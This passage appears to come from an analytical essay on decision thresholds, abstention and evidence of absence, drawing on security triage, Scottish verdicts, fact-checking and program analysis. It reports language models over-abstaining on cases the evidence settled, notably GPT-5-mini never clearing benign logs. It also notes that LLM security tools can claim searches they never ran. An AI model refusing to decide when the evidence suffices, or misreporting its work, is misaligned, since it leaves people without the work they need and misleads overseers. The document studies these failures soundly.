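Now suppose that each observation is a log check that comes back suspicious in 70% of harmful cases and 30% of benign ones. A suspicious result multiplies the ratio by 7/3 and a clean one by 3/7. Teng and Ertin (2015), in *Wald-Kernel*, give the usual approximation for how long the test takes:

average for benign cases ≈ [(1 − α) × ln((1 − α)/β) − α × ln((1 − β)/α)] / D

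average for harmful cases ≈ [(1 − β) × ln((1 − β)/α) − β × ln((1 − α)/β)] / D

Here D is the average evidence per observation, which for these checks is 0.4 × ln(7/3), or about 0.34. The formulas give about 19 checks for a benign case and 9 for a harmful one.

The approximations assume that the ratio lands exactly on a threshold, but real evidence moves it in whole steps, so it overshoots. The system in this example flags a case when suspicious results outnumber clean ones by four, and clears it when clean results outnumber suspicious ones by nine. An exact calculation gives an average of 21.4 checks for clean cases and 10.0 for cases that should be flagged, with a false-alarm rate of 3.4% and a miss rate of 0.05%. A test that fixed the number of checks in advance would need 33 for every case to stay within the same two error limits.

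Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with equal or lower error rates can use fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that this result does not fully cover the bars people use in practice. Wald's formulas for the bars are approximations, and they guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β, so one rate could exceed its limit. Bars of 1/α and β keep both rates within their limits but require some extra observations. In the log-check example, these stricter bars are 20 and 1/1,000, which still amount to four steps up and nine steps down, so the guarantee requires no extra observations. The overshoot can be large when single observations are very informative. In QuantEcon's simulation, the target error rates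 were 5% and 10%, but the actual rates were 1.2% and 2.2%, and the average run lasted only 1.59 observations.

A company that wants to tolerate no misses can set β to zero, which puts the lower threshold at zero. The accumulated ratio never reaches zero, so the test never clears a case. Fischer and Ramdas describe this test, which eventually flags every harmful case and at most a share α of benign ones. With α at 5%, at least 95% of benign cases would stay open forever.

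The test also depends on accurate likelihood ratios. Teng and Ertin point out that errors in estimating these ratios accumulate with each observation, which affects both the error rates and the length of the test. In the mail-account alert, software that treated the seven related logins as independent suspicious results, each with a ratio of 7/3, would flag the account at the fourth login.

Wald's thresholds do not depend on how common harm is, because α is the error rate among benign cases and β is the error rate among harmful ones. When an alert with an 18% prior probability of harm reaches the upper threshold, that probability rises to about 81%, but for raw activity with a prior of one in 10,000 it rises only to about 0.2%. A company that wants a particular level of certainty therefore has to include the prior odds in the running total. Teng and Ertin's algorithm does this by starting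 the total at the logarithm of the prior odds instead of at zero.

### What an undecided case should cost

Wald's test assumes that another observation is always available, but often an undecided case must be handed to someone else. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should do this. Suppose a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1, a correct verdict 0, and a case handed over t. The system should give the more probable verdict if its probability is at least 1 − t, and otherwise hand the case over. If t is 0.1, the system flags a case when the probability that flagging is correct is at least 90%, clears it when that probability is at most 10%, and hands over the rest. If t is more than 0.5, the system should never hand a case over, because the more probable of two verdicts has at least a 50% chance of being right.

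Verdicts at the edge of the undecided band are wrong with probability t, the penalty for leaving a case undecided. Widening the band slightly therefore prevents about t errors for each extra case handed over, or about one error for every ten cases when t is 0.1.

The same reasoning works when the two errors have different costs. With the earlier costs of $20 for a review and $10,000 for a missed attack, the lower threshold is again 0.2%. If taking a harmless machine off the network costs $2,000, disconnecting a machine without review costs less than reviewing it when (1 − p) × $2,000 is less than $20, so the upper threshold is 99%. These are the two thresholds of the company described at the start.

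That calculation assumes an analyst who never makes a mistake. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, note that a fixed penalty for rejection is a special case, in which the next decision maker's expected loss is the same for every case handed over. Medicine has a well-known version that allows for fallible tests. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat immediately, or order a test and treat only if the result is positive. Their two thresholds are:

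testing threshold = (F × R + T) / (F × R + S × B)

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − F) × R − T) / ((1 − F) × R + (1 − S) × B)

S is the share of sick patients who test positive, and F is the share of healthy patients who do. B is the benefit of treating a sick patient, R is the harm of treating a healthy one, and T is the harm done by the test itself. The doctor should withhold treatment below the testing threshold, treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold, and test between the two.

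An analyst's review can serve as the test. The analysts in the earlier calculation recognize 80% of the attacks they review and mistakenly act on 2% of benign alerts. With a $20 review and the same costs as before, the testing threshold is again about 0.75%, and the test-treatment threshold is about 49%. When the probability of an attack is above 49%, the company should take the machine off the network without a review, because the analysts would wrongly release one real attack in five.

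Allowing for reviewers' mistakes narrows the undecided band from 0.2%–99% to 0.75%–49%. The band narrows further as reviews get more expensive, and at $1,300 a review the two thresholds would meet at about 16.7%. A company with no analysts, which must either act or clear, would use that same threshold. A case is worth leaving undecided only if the next step is likely enough to change the verdict to justify its cost.

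### Scotland's "not proven" verdict

Until the end of 2025, a Scottish criminal court could acquit by finding the accused not guilty or the case not proven. The system of three verdicts dated from 1728, and in the late 1990s juries used "not proven" for about a third of their acquittals. Many people understood it as the verdict for an undecided case, in which the jury did not have enough evidence to convict but was not convinced that the accused was innocent.

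In law, however, the verdict was an acquittal with the same effect as "not guilty". It did not send the case to another court or start a search for more evidence. It had no separate legal function because the burden of proof already required a jury that could not decide to acquit. The extra verdict gave the public some indication of the jury's doubts, but its meaning was unclear. Research with mock juries in 2019 suggested that jurors understood it inconsistently and were confused about its effect.

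The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2025) received Royal Assent on 30 October 2025 and provided for the removal of the not proven verdict. According to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025), the change applies to new trials from 1 January 2026 and should make decisions clearer and fairer. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains that the verdict remains available in some older cases, including jury trials in which the jury heard the indictment before that date.

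Opponents of abolishing the "not proven" verdict had argued that abolition would lead to more wrongful convictions, because jurors who would have chosen that verdict would have to choose between guilty and not guilty. The Act also requires at least ten of the 15 jurors to vote for conviction, rather than a simple majority, which should make wrongful convictions less likely. The Law Society of Scotland's *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025) called the changes untested. In June 2026, the WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026) reported that no one had fully assessed their practical effect, so it is too early to tell whether the two changes offset each other.

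The third verdict "not proven" lasted almost 300 years, but as a second kind of acquittal. A security team can easily create the same thing by letting analysts close alerts as "inconclusive". If nobody looks at those alerts again, the team has cleared them, and it should count any attacks among them as misses. "Inconclusive" is a separate outcome only if it leads to a different action, such as another search or a temporary restriction on the account.

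### Too many undecided cases

A third outcome that triggers further investigation can create too much work. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a triage system from large language models with four possible outcomes: malicious, benign, uncertain, and requires further investigation. The last sends the case back for another round of log searches, with a limit of two rounds. The researchers gave the system an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and half an hour of logs from a web server. One set of logs covered an attack that included password guessing, and the other covered a quiet period. They ran four models 100 times on each set.

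| Model | Attack runs called malicious | Quiet runs called benign | Quiet runs left uncertain | Quiet runs sent for a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 89 | 10 | 75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 52 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 | 85 | 14 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini identified the attack every time but never cleared the quiet logs. It requested a second round of searches in 98 of the 100 quiet runs and still returned an uncertain verdict each time. A company using it this way would pay for the searches and still send every benign alert to an analyst. Together, the four models returned an uncertain verdict in 172 of the 400 quiet runs and cleared only seven of the 400 attack runs.

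Eilertsen and colleagues defend this balance, arguing that an uncertain verdict is better than a wrong one and that a system that settles some of the alerts still saves analysts time. This is reasonable for Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3, which cleared most of the quiet runs. GPT-5-mini's uncertain verdicts saved no time. They were all on harmless cases, so a company could have treated them as clearances without making a mistake here, but it could not safely do so elsewhere, because the experiment included only one attack scenario. The 100 runs reused the same logs, so they mostly measure how consistent each model is.

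Declining to decide is an error when the evidence is good enough. Pavlíček and colleagues measured the effect of this error by having language models check 300 factual claims, each against a fixed packet of evidence. The correct answer was "supported" or "refuted" for 210 claims, "not enough information" for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45. A 9-billion-parameter model got 186 claims right, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got only 156, mainly because it answered "not enough information" 151 times, compared with 93 for the smaller model.

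When the larger model did decide, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model. Its caution avoided 22 wrong decisions but also lost 35 right ones, and it correctly answered "not enough information" for only five more claims. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men, so the larger model declined to decide, while the smaller one accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had.

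Counting correct answers penalizes an unnecessary abstention as much as a wrong verdict. Chow's separate penalty for abstaining can reverse the ranking of the two models. The smaller model gave 50 wrong verdicts and 60 unnecessary abstentions, and the larger one gave 28 and 113. If the penalty for an unnecessary abstention is less than about 42% of the penalty for a wrong verdict, the larger model is the better choice. It was also more reliable when the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The larger model still reached a verdict on 21 of the 300 claims, compared with 43 for the smaller one. The larger model might have done better with different instructions, since the researchers had developed theirs with the smaller model.

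Strict rules about evidence can have the same effect as a cautious model. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a system called a Tribunal, in which models propose findings backed by quotations, another model audits them, and a program issues a verdict only if enough findings survive. With the 9-billion-parameter model in every role, the Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, and the same model working alone had been right about 63 of those. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, while the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In a hearing that used the larger model, the auditor upheld the finding that these figures refuted the claim, but the program rejected it because the claim did not state a period for the comparison, and the hearing ended without a verdict.

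### When time runs out

Every investigation has to stop at some point, so a system that allows an undecided outcome still needs a default verdict. The choice of default can affect error rates more than the two thresholds do. Suppose the company running the log checks allows only ten per case. After ten checks, about 94% of benign cases and 30% of harmful ones have reached neither threshold. If the default is to flag, the false-alarm rate rises to 96%, though the company set a limit of 5%. If the default is to clear, the miss rate rises to 30%, though the limit was 0.1%.

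When a case is still undecided after the last check, one compromise is to flag it if suspicious results outnumber clean ones and clear it otherwise. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% and a miss rate of about 15%. A company that knows the prior probabilities and how harmful each kind of error is can do better by comparing its final probability with the single threshold based on those harms. With only ten checks of this quality, though, no rule can keep misses below 0.1% without flagging most benign cases.

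An undecided case can also default to another procedure's verdict. When Pavlíček and colleagues used the 9-billion-parameter model's own answer wherever the Tribunal abstained, the combination got 195 claims right, compared with 186 for the model alone and 164 for the Tribunal alone. The fallback recovered most of what the Tribunal had lost by abstaining. The gain over the model alone is small enough that it could be chance, and a majority vote over five answers from the model did as well, with 196 right.

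A developer of AI models faces the same choice when its tests do not settle how dangerous a new model is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a Critical level for cybersecurity, above High. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. It did so without having shown that the model was at that level, so the burden of persuasion was on clearing the model, and OpenAI treated the undecided case as a flag.

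OpenAI then named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The final verdict agreed with the default, but one case is weak evidence of how often such a rule would restrict a model that turned out to be less capable. The words "cannot rule out" also do not specify a standard of proof. Taken literally, they would restrict every new model, since no finite set of tests can reduce the probability of a dangerous capability to zero. For the same reason, Wald's test never clears a case if the miss rate is set to zero. A developer that wants the rule to clear some models has to state in advance how much doubt it will accept.

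## When finding nothing shows that nothing is there

An alert is harmful if at least one of the events behind it was part of an attack (an existential claim), and harmless only if none of them was (a universal claim). An analyst who catches an intruder using a stolen password can therefore stop looking, but one who has run ten searches and found nothing may have missed an attack that an eleventh would have found.

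Standage (2011) complains in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe* that people often demand proof that a technology does no harm, which he thinks is as impossible as proving that there are no black swans. If he is right, no search can clear an alert with certainty. But a triage system only needs the probability of harm to be low enough, and a good enough search that finds nothing can lower it to that level.

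### Whether anyone can prove a negative

The philosopher Steven Hales (2005) argues in *You Can Prove a Negative* that negative claims can be proved, contrary to popular belief. For one thing, whether a claim is negative depends on its wording. Every statement is logically equivalent to the denial of its own denial, so anyone who proves a positive claim has also proved a negative one. An employee who proves that she made all seven logins to her mail account has also proved that no intruder made them.

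In a later version of the essay, Hales gives a valid argument that unicorns never existed: if they had, there would be evidence in the fossil record, and there is none. An analyst can argue in the same way that no intruder guessed the password, because if one had, the log would contain failed logins, and it contains none. The "if" premise in either argument may be false, since a rare animal might leave no fossils and an intruder might guess correctly the first time.

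Hales also considers the objection that Bigfoot could always be hiding in the next stand of trees. He replies that inductive arguments never give certainty, whether the claim is positive or negative. His example is the belief that all swans are white, which looked secure until people found black swans in Australia. But that belief is a universal claim with positive wording, and a single observation was enough to refute it. The example shows that it doesn't matter whether a claim is worded positively or negatively, but it also supports the premise that universal claims are harder to establish than existential ones.

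Even a universal claim is easy to prove if someone can check every instance. The search of the mail account's log found no logins from outside the company network during the three minutes searched. If the log is complete, that finding is as reliable as finding an outside login would have been. It is harder to prove that the alert is harmless, because that claim also covers events the log may not have recorded and attack methods nobody thought to search for.

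### When an argument from ignorance is sound

An argument from ignorance treats a claim as false because nobody has proved it true, or as true because nobody has proved it false. Logic textbooks usually list it as a fallacy. "Nobody has shown that this account was compromised, so it wasn't" is a bad argument if nobody has looked, but a good one if somebody has looked in a way that would very probably have revealed a compromise. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) gives the example of someone who looks for their keys on a bookshelf, sees only books, and concludes that the keys are not there. Not seeing the keys is strong evidence because keys on a bookshelf are easy to see.

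The philosopher Elliott Sober uses the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly finding nothing supports the conclusion that nothing is there. If finding a sign of harm would raise the probability of harm, finding none must lower it, at least slightly. The probability before a search is the average of the two possible probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is, so if one is higher than the starting probability, the other must be lower. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong whenever the search had any chance of finding something.

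The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is nearly right when a search had little chance of finding the thing even if it existed. Sober's main example is the search for fossils of intermediate forms, which bears on whether two species share an ancestor. Researchers might have only a 1% chance of finding a fossil of an intermediate form that did exist. Finding one would settle the question, but finding none would be evidence of absence far too weak to matter, with a likelihood ratio of 0.99.

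The averaging argument also rules out treating every result as a sign of guilt. In February 1942, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of enemy sabotage on the West Coast was the most ominous sign of all, because it convinced him that saboteurs were waiting to act together. But there would also have been no sabotage if there were no saboteurs, so the lack of it could not distinguish between those two possibilities. It did count against saboteurs who would have acted at once, so overall it should have made Warren less worried. An analyst makes the same mistake by treating an ordinary, complete log as the mark of a careful intruder. A gap in the log can reasonably raise suspicion, because ordinary activity would have filled it.

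A court that acquits someone because the prosecution has not proved guilt is applying its default verdict. It is not arguing from ignorance, because the acquittal need not mean that the defendant is probably innocent. Likewise, a security team that closes unproven alerts by default should not count those closures as evidence that the activity was benign.

### The value of an empty search

Let p be the probability of harm before the search and s the search sensitivity, which is the probability that the search finds signs of harm when harm is present. Assume for now that it never finds such signs in a benign case. Of all cases, a share p × (1 − s) are harmful but produce an empty search, and a share 1 − p are benign and produce an empty search. Therefore:

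probability of harm after an empty search = p × (1 − s) / (p × (1 − s) + 1 − p)

An empty search with sensitivity s multiplies the odds of harm by 1 − s, and each further independent search that finds nothing multiplies the odds again. The table starts from the earlier alert with an 18% prior and assumes each search has 80% sensitivity.

| Empty searches | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
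| One | 4.2% |
| Two | 0.87% |
| Three | 0.18% |

With the running example's threshold of 0.2%, it takes three empty searches with 80% sensitivity to clear the alert. A single empty search would have to multiply the odds of 18 to 82 by no more than about 0.009, which requires a sensitivity of about 99.1%. If the prior were 2%, two of the 80% searches would be enough, and if it were 50%, the team would need four.

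Real searches also produce false hits. If a search finds apparent signs of harm in a share f of benign cases, an empty result multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − s) / (1 − f), which is closer to 1 than it would be without false hits. With a false-hit rate of 10%, three empty searches leave a 0.24% probability of harm, just above the threshold.

The false-hit rate also determines whether a hit is stronger evidence than an empty result. If s is the sensitivity and f is the false-hit rate, a hit multiplies the odds of harm by s / f, and an empty result divides them by (1 − f) / (1 − s). A search for the name of a known attack tool might have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-hit rate of 0.1%. A hit would then multiply the odds by 800, but an empty result would divide them by only about 5. A search for any unusual login might have a sensitivity of 99% and a false-hit rate of 10%. A hit would then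 multiply the odds by about 10, while an empty result would divide them by 90. The two results are equally strong when the miss rate equals the false-hit rate. The premise that harmlessness is harder to establish than harm therefore holds only for searches with a miss rate higher than their false-hit rate.

### Searches that share a blind spot

Three searches that each catch 80% of attacks are enough only if they fail independently. If they all miss the same attacks, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability of harm stays at 4.2%, as it was after the first.

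Most cases lie in between. Suppose 5% of attacks leave no trace in any log the company keeps, and the searches are independent for the remaining 95%. If each search still has an overall sensitivity of 80%, three empty results leave a probability of harm of about 1.2% instead of 0.18%. A hundred empty results would leave about 1.1%, because no search can find the attacks that leave no trace. To reach 0.2%, the team would have to reduce the share of attacks missing from its logs to less than about 0.9%, however many searches it runs.

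Searching a different source is therefore worth more than querying the same one again. If an intruder has deleted entries from the mail server's log, ten differently worded queries for those entries will all return nothing, but the company's firewall log might still show the intruder's connection. Asking a second analyst or language model to read the same log is also less useful than it looks if both readers tend to overlook the same things.

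### Failed, misplaced and sound searches

A search can produce nothing in three ways. It can fail to run, for instance because the log server timed out. It can cover the wrong place or time, for instance the wrong machine, or the wrong hour because someone confused local time with universal time. Or it can cover the right place and time and find no signs of harm. Only the last is evidence that the activity was benign. A failed or misplaced search would have produced nothing whether or not there had been an attack, so its empty result has a likelihood ratio of 1.

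A misplaced search is especially hard to recognize because it returns zero results without an error message, as a sound search does when there is nothing to find. If 10% of a company's searches are misplaced and nobody notices, a nominal sensitivity of 80% is really 72%. Three empty results then leave a 0.48% probability of harm, even if the mistakes are independent. One empty result from a search that is misplaced 2% of the time, but would otherwise find every attack, leaves a probability of about 0.44%. In tests on ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark for triage systems, empty searches were linked to missed attacks.

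One safeguard is to check first that the query finds something that should be there. A query about the mail account should find the seven logins that set off the alert. If it doesn't, its failure to find an intruder is not evidence that there wasn't one.

Software based on language models can also report a search that it never ran. Elastic, which sells security software, recommends checking whether a model ran a query and read the result. It considers a confident answer given without running a query the most dangerous failure in an automated security operations center. That is a vendor's judgment rather than a measurement, but the check is easy because software can keep its own record of every query.

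### The rule of three

A company that relies on a search's sensitivity has to measure it, and a perfect test result can be misleading. If the search misses none of the known targets in n independent trials, then by the rule of three its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The derivation is short. If the event has a probability r on each trial, the probability of n trials without it is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the rate at which this probability equals 5%:

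(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is approximately −r, so r is about 3/n. At any higher rate, n trials would pass without the event less than 5% of the time.

Suppose a company takes a random sample of 300 alerts that its software has cleared, re-examines them thoroughly and finds no attacks. It can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its clearances are wrong. To lower that limit to 0.2%, it would have to re-examine about 1,500 alerts without finding an attack, which would cost $30,000 at $20 a review. If the re-examination itself catches only 80% of attacks, the limit after 1,500 clean results rises to 0.25%.

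To establish that a search has a sensitivity of at least 99.1%, a company would need to test it on about 330 known attacks without a single miss. The result would apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, so a search that finds all of last year's attacks might still miss a new kind.

### A program that checks every execution

Some questions about harm can be answered more strongly than by repeated searches that find nothing. A static analyser is software that looks for bugs in code without running it, and most of its warnings can be false alarms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that one execution that triggers the error is enough to confirm a bug, but dismissing a warning requires ruling out every such execution. The paper's system, EVIDENT, tries to rule them all out instead of asking a language model whether a warning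 looks false.

One of their examples comes from the audio code in an Android phone's kernel, the core of its operating system. The code rejects any value above 16, then uses the value to limit how many entries it writes to a 16-entry array. But the value can be a very large negative number, which passes the check and turns into 17 when the program copies it into a smaller type of variable, so the program writes past the end of the array. A language model or a person reading those lines could easily conclude that the write is safe. An earlier filter based on a language model and a manual review had the same blind spot and both missed the bug, so the second check didn't help.

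Precise analysis can catch such a bug, but running it on the whole Linux kernel is impractical. EVIDENT therefore has a language model write a harness, a small program that sets up the conditions needed to analyse the suspicious code. An established static analyser, Frama-C/Eva, then considers every value the variables could take in that harness. If the analyser rules out the error, no execution of the harness can trigger that error.

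The harness may still leave out something that matters in the original program. In the audio example, the model could restrict the value to between 0 and 16, and the analyser would correctly find no error because the harness had excluded the bug. EVIDENT requires the model to let each relevant number take any value its type allows. It then checks that the harness has not narrowed those values, that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation, and that the analysis has not skipped an earlier step in the reported path. In one harness, the model gave a data structure the wrong layout, and the analysis finished normally and found no error without ever reaching the suspicious operation. The second check is designed to catch this kind of failure.

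If a harness fails a check, the model can try to repair it. EVIDENT has three outcomes:

- "Not a bug" means that the harness passed the checks and the analyser ruled out the error.
- "Still a bug" means that the analysis finished but could not rule out the error. It does not mean that EVIDENT has confirmed a bug.
- "Unresolved" means that EVIDENT could not produce an acceptable harness or a usable analysis.

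Only the first outcome removes a warning, so the system keeps warnings by default. Many of its mistakes also lead it to keep them. For example, if the harness leaves out a check that the original program makes before running the suspicious code, the analyser considers inputs that could never reach that code. This can make the system keep a false alarm, but it cannot make it remove a warning about a real bug.

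Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers: 40 confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with BugLens, an existing filter, and Codex, a coding agent, both of which let a language model make the final decision. They also tried telling Codex to prioritize avoiding missed bugs. The table shows the results with GPT-5.5.

| System | False alarms removed (of 160) | Confirmed bugs removed (of 40) | Accuracy |
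|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid misses | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |

The systems that let GPT-5.5 decide missed 27.5% to 45% of the bugs. EVIDENT missed no bugs with any of the four language models tested, and it removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms. With the weaker models, it mainly left more warnings unresolved.

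EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy in the table because accuracy counts a missed bug and a retained false alarm as equally bad. It keeps 25 more false alarms and 14 more bugs than BugLens, so it is the better choice if missing a bug is more than about 1.8 times as bad as reviewing a false alarm. In this sample, one warning in five is a real bug. If the proportion were one in 50 and the error rates stayed the same, missing a bug would have to be about 22 times as bad for EVIDENT to remain the better choice. That still seems likely for a flaw that could let an attacker into a phone's kernel.

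Further experiments suggest that both the analyser and the restrictions on the model matter. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and no checks followed, the system dismissed more false alarms (116) but also nine confirmed bugs, eight of them because the model had made the range of inputs too narrow. Requiring the full range reduced the missed bugs to one, and adding the checks caught that one too. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the finished harnesses and the analyser's results and let it decide which warnings to dismiss, it dismissed four fewer false alarms than EVIDENT and also dismissed four confirmed bugs. In three of the four missed bugs, it had reasoned incorrectly about how the programming language handles integers.

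The checks do not prove that the harness preserves every execution that could trigger the bug. For example, they test each number's range separately, so they could miss a harness that wrongly restricts how two inputs relate to each other. Li and colleagues used a different model to develop the checks and finalized them before the main evaluation, but they developed them on the same 200 warnings, so results on new warnings could be worse. In addition, 39 of the 40 bugs came from a single detector.

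Finding no misses in 40 bugs puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 7.5% by the rule of three, or 7.2% without the approximation. All four models were tested on the same 40 bugs, so their combined results aren't equivalent to a test on 160. The count alone cannot show that EVIDENT almost never misses a bug. The better reason to trust its clearances is that the analyser considers every execution of the harness, so it could miss a bug only if a faulty harness passed the checks or the analysis itself contained a mistake.

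### Filtering warnings at Tencent

In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results from using language models to filter warnings. They studied 433 warnings, 105 of them real bugs, from the advertising software of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to extract the conditions along a path through the code, and a language model to help judge whether an execution could satisfy them. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the language model.

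The method's recall ranged from 75% to 88%, so it missed between 12% and 25% of the real bugs. The researchers describe this recall as high, but it is below the 90% that they say companies expect. With the model that missed 12%, about one in 25 of the warnings it dismissed was a real bug. The researchers therefore say that some manual review is still necessary.

These miss rates are still lower than those of the systems that let GPT-5.5 decide about kernel warnings, even though Du and colleagues used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. Part of the difference is probably that most of the Tencent warnings involved only short fragments of code, whereas a kernel driver often depends on code elsewhere in the system. The Tencent warnings that every method failed on were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditional statements.

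The Tencent test may also have been easier because Du and colleagues left out warnings with incomplete code or context, and those that reviewers could not settle. A filter used in practice would have to handle such warnings too, and they are likely to be among the hardest to clear. The studies also covered different kinds of bugs and used different filtering methods, and neither tested its best system on the other's warnings, so they cannot show how much of the difference comes from EVIDENT's stricter rule.

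Tencent's review process requires more for clearing a warning than for flagging a bug. Developers examine every warning, and a different reviewer then checks those they have called false alarms. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model could replace one of these two rounds. A model that misses 12% of bugs and a human reviewer who misses 10% would together miss 1.2% if their mistakes were independent, but as many as 10% if the model also missed every bug the reviewer did. The model's written explanations cut the average time for checking a warning from about ten minutes to three, but a reviewer who starts from them is also more likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

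## Signs of innocence that an attacker can fake

Attackers can adapt to a search by planting signs of innocence. An intruder with a stolen password can log in during office hours or quote the number of a real work order. Both actions look innocent, but they are evidence of innocence only if honest users take them more often than attackers do.

In the earlier example, a work order covered 60% of benign alerts and 20% of harmful ones. Suppose attackers who have no order learn to forge one. The table starts from a 2% prior.

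| Attackers without an order who forge one | Harmful alerts with an order | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm, given an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.33 | 0.7% |
| 25% | 40% | 0.67 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 60% | 1 | 2.0% |
| All | 100% | 1.67 | 3.3% |

Once half of these attackers forge an order, having one no longer affects the odds. If they all do, an order becomes grounds for suspicion, because attackers are more likely than administrators to have one. Attackers who realized this would forge fewer, so if forging has no downside and the company keeps its estimates up to date, the ratio should settle near 1. The danger is that a company will keep using the old ratio of one third.

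Evidence of innocence should count for less if an attacker can fake it. Reaching the probability of innocence required to clear an alert then takes more evidence or a different kind. The required probability stays the same, because it depends on how much harm is done by wrongly flagging something innocent and by wrongly clearing an attack.

### The browser padlock

Web browsers used to show a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection, and many people took it to mean that the site was honest. But phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, could display it too. The security company PhishLabs found that the share doing so rose from 25% to 49% in the year to the third quarter of 2018 (Krebs on Security, 2018). Its figure was almost three-quarters by the end of 2019 and 84% a year later, according to reports from APWG, an industry association that studies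 phishing (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2019*; *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2020*, 2021).

Phishing sites could easily display the browser's padlock icon. A site needs a certificate to display it, and 89% of the certificates on phishing sites in late 2020 were of the weakest kind, which is often free and confirms only that the applicant controls the domain name. This check can work correctly and still fail to expose a phishing site, because a thief who has registered a domain name does control it.

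In 2023, Google replaced the lock icon that Chrome showed for encrypted (HTTPS) connections. By then, more than 99% of pages in Chrome loaded over such connections, and nearly all phishing sites used them too, according to HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*. iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* adds that only 11% of participants in a Google study correctly understood what the icon meant.

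When nearly every honest site displays a sign, its absence can help to flag a site even if its presence is nearly useless for clearing one. If 84% of phishing sites and 99% of honest ones have a padlock, seeing a padlock multiplies the odds of phishing by about 0.85, while not seeing one multiplies them by 16. The two percentages come from different years and count different things, so the comparison is rough.

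### What makes a sign hard to copy

Michael Spence's 1973 signalling model describes a similar problem in hiring. Employers cannot observe ability directly, but able workers can obtain some sign of it, such as a qualification, with less money or effort than others need. The sign is informative if only able workers find it worth obtaining.

For a security example, suppose that getting an alert cleared immediately is worth $50 to an honest administrator, who avoids an interruption, and $3,000 to an attacker. The company could ask for any of these signs:

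| Sign | Cost to an administrator | Cost to an attacker | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short written explanation | $2 | $2 | Both |
| A report that takes a day to write | $400 | $400 | Attackers only |
| A manager's confirmation by phone | $10 | $5,000 | Administrators only |

The short explanation does not separate administrators from attackers because both have enough to gain from being cleared to write one. The long report is worse because only attackers have enough at stake to write one. Making a sign harder to produce doesn't help if it is equally hard for everyone and attackers gain more from being cleared. The manager's confirmation works because an attacker would have to deceive or impersonate a second person. In this example, a sign separates the groups if it costs an administrator less than $50 and an attacker more than $3,000.

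Language models have made written explanations much easier to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short tasks. Before language models became common, a one-standard-deviation increase in how closely an application was tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their price by $26. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models became common, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted completion. In a simulation of the earlier market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

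In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined an AI writing tool that the same site introduced in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored cover letter and a callback from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which these were. Less able workers are not attackers, but an honest administrator could lose out in the same way, because her careful account of a maintenance job is weaker evidence of innocence if an intruder can generate one just as good.

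### Faked alarms

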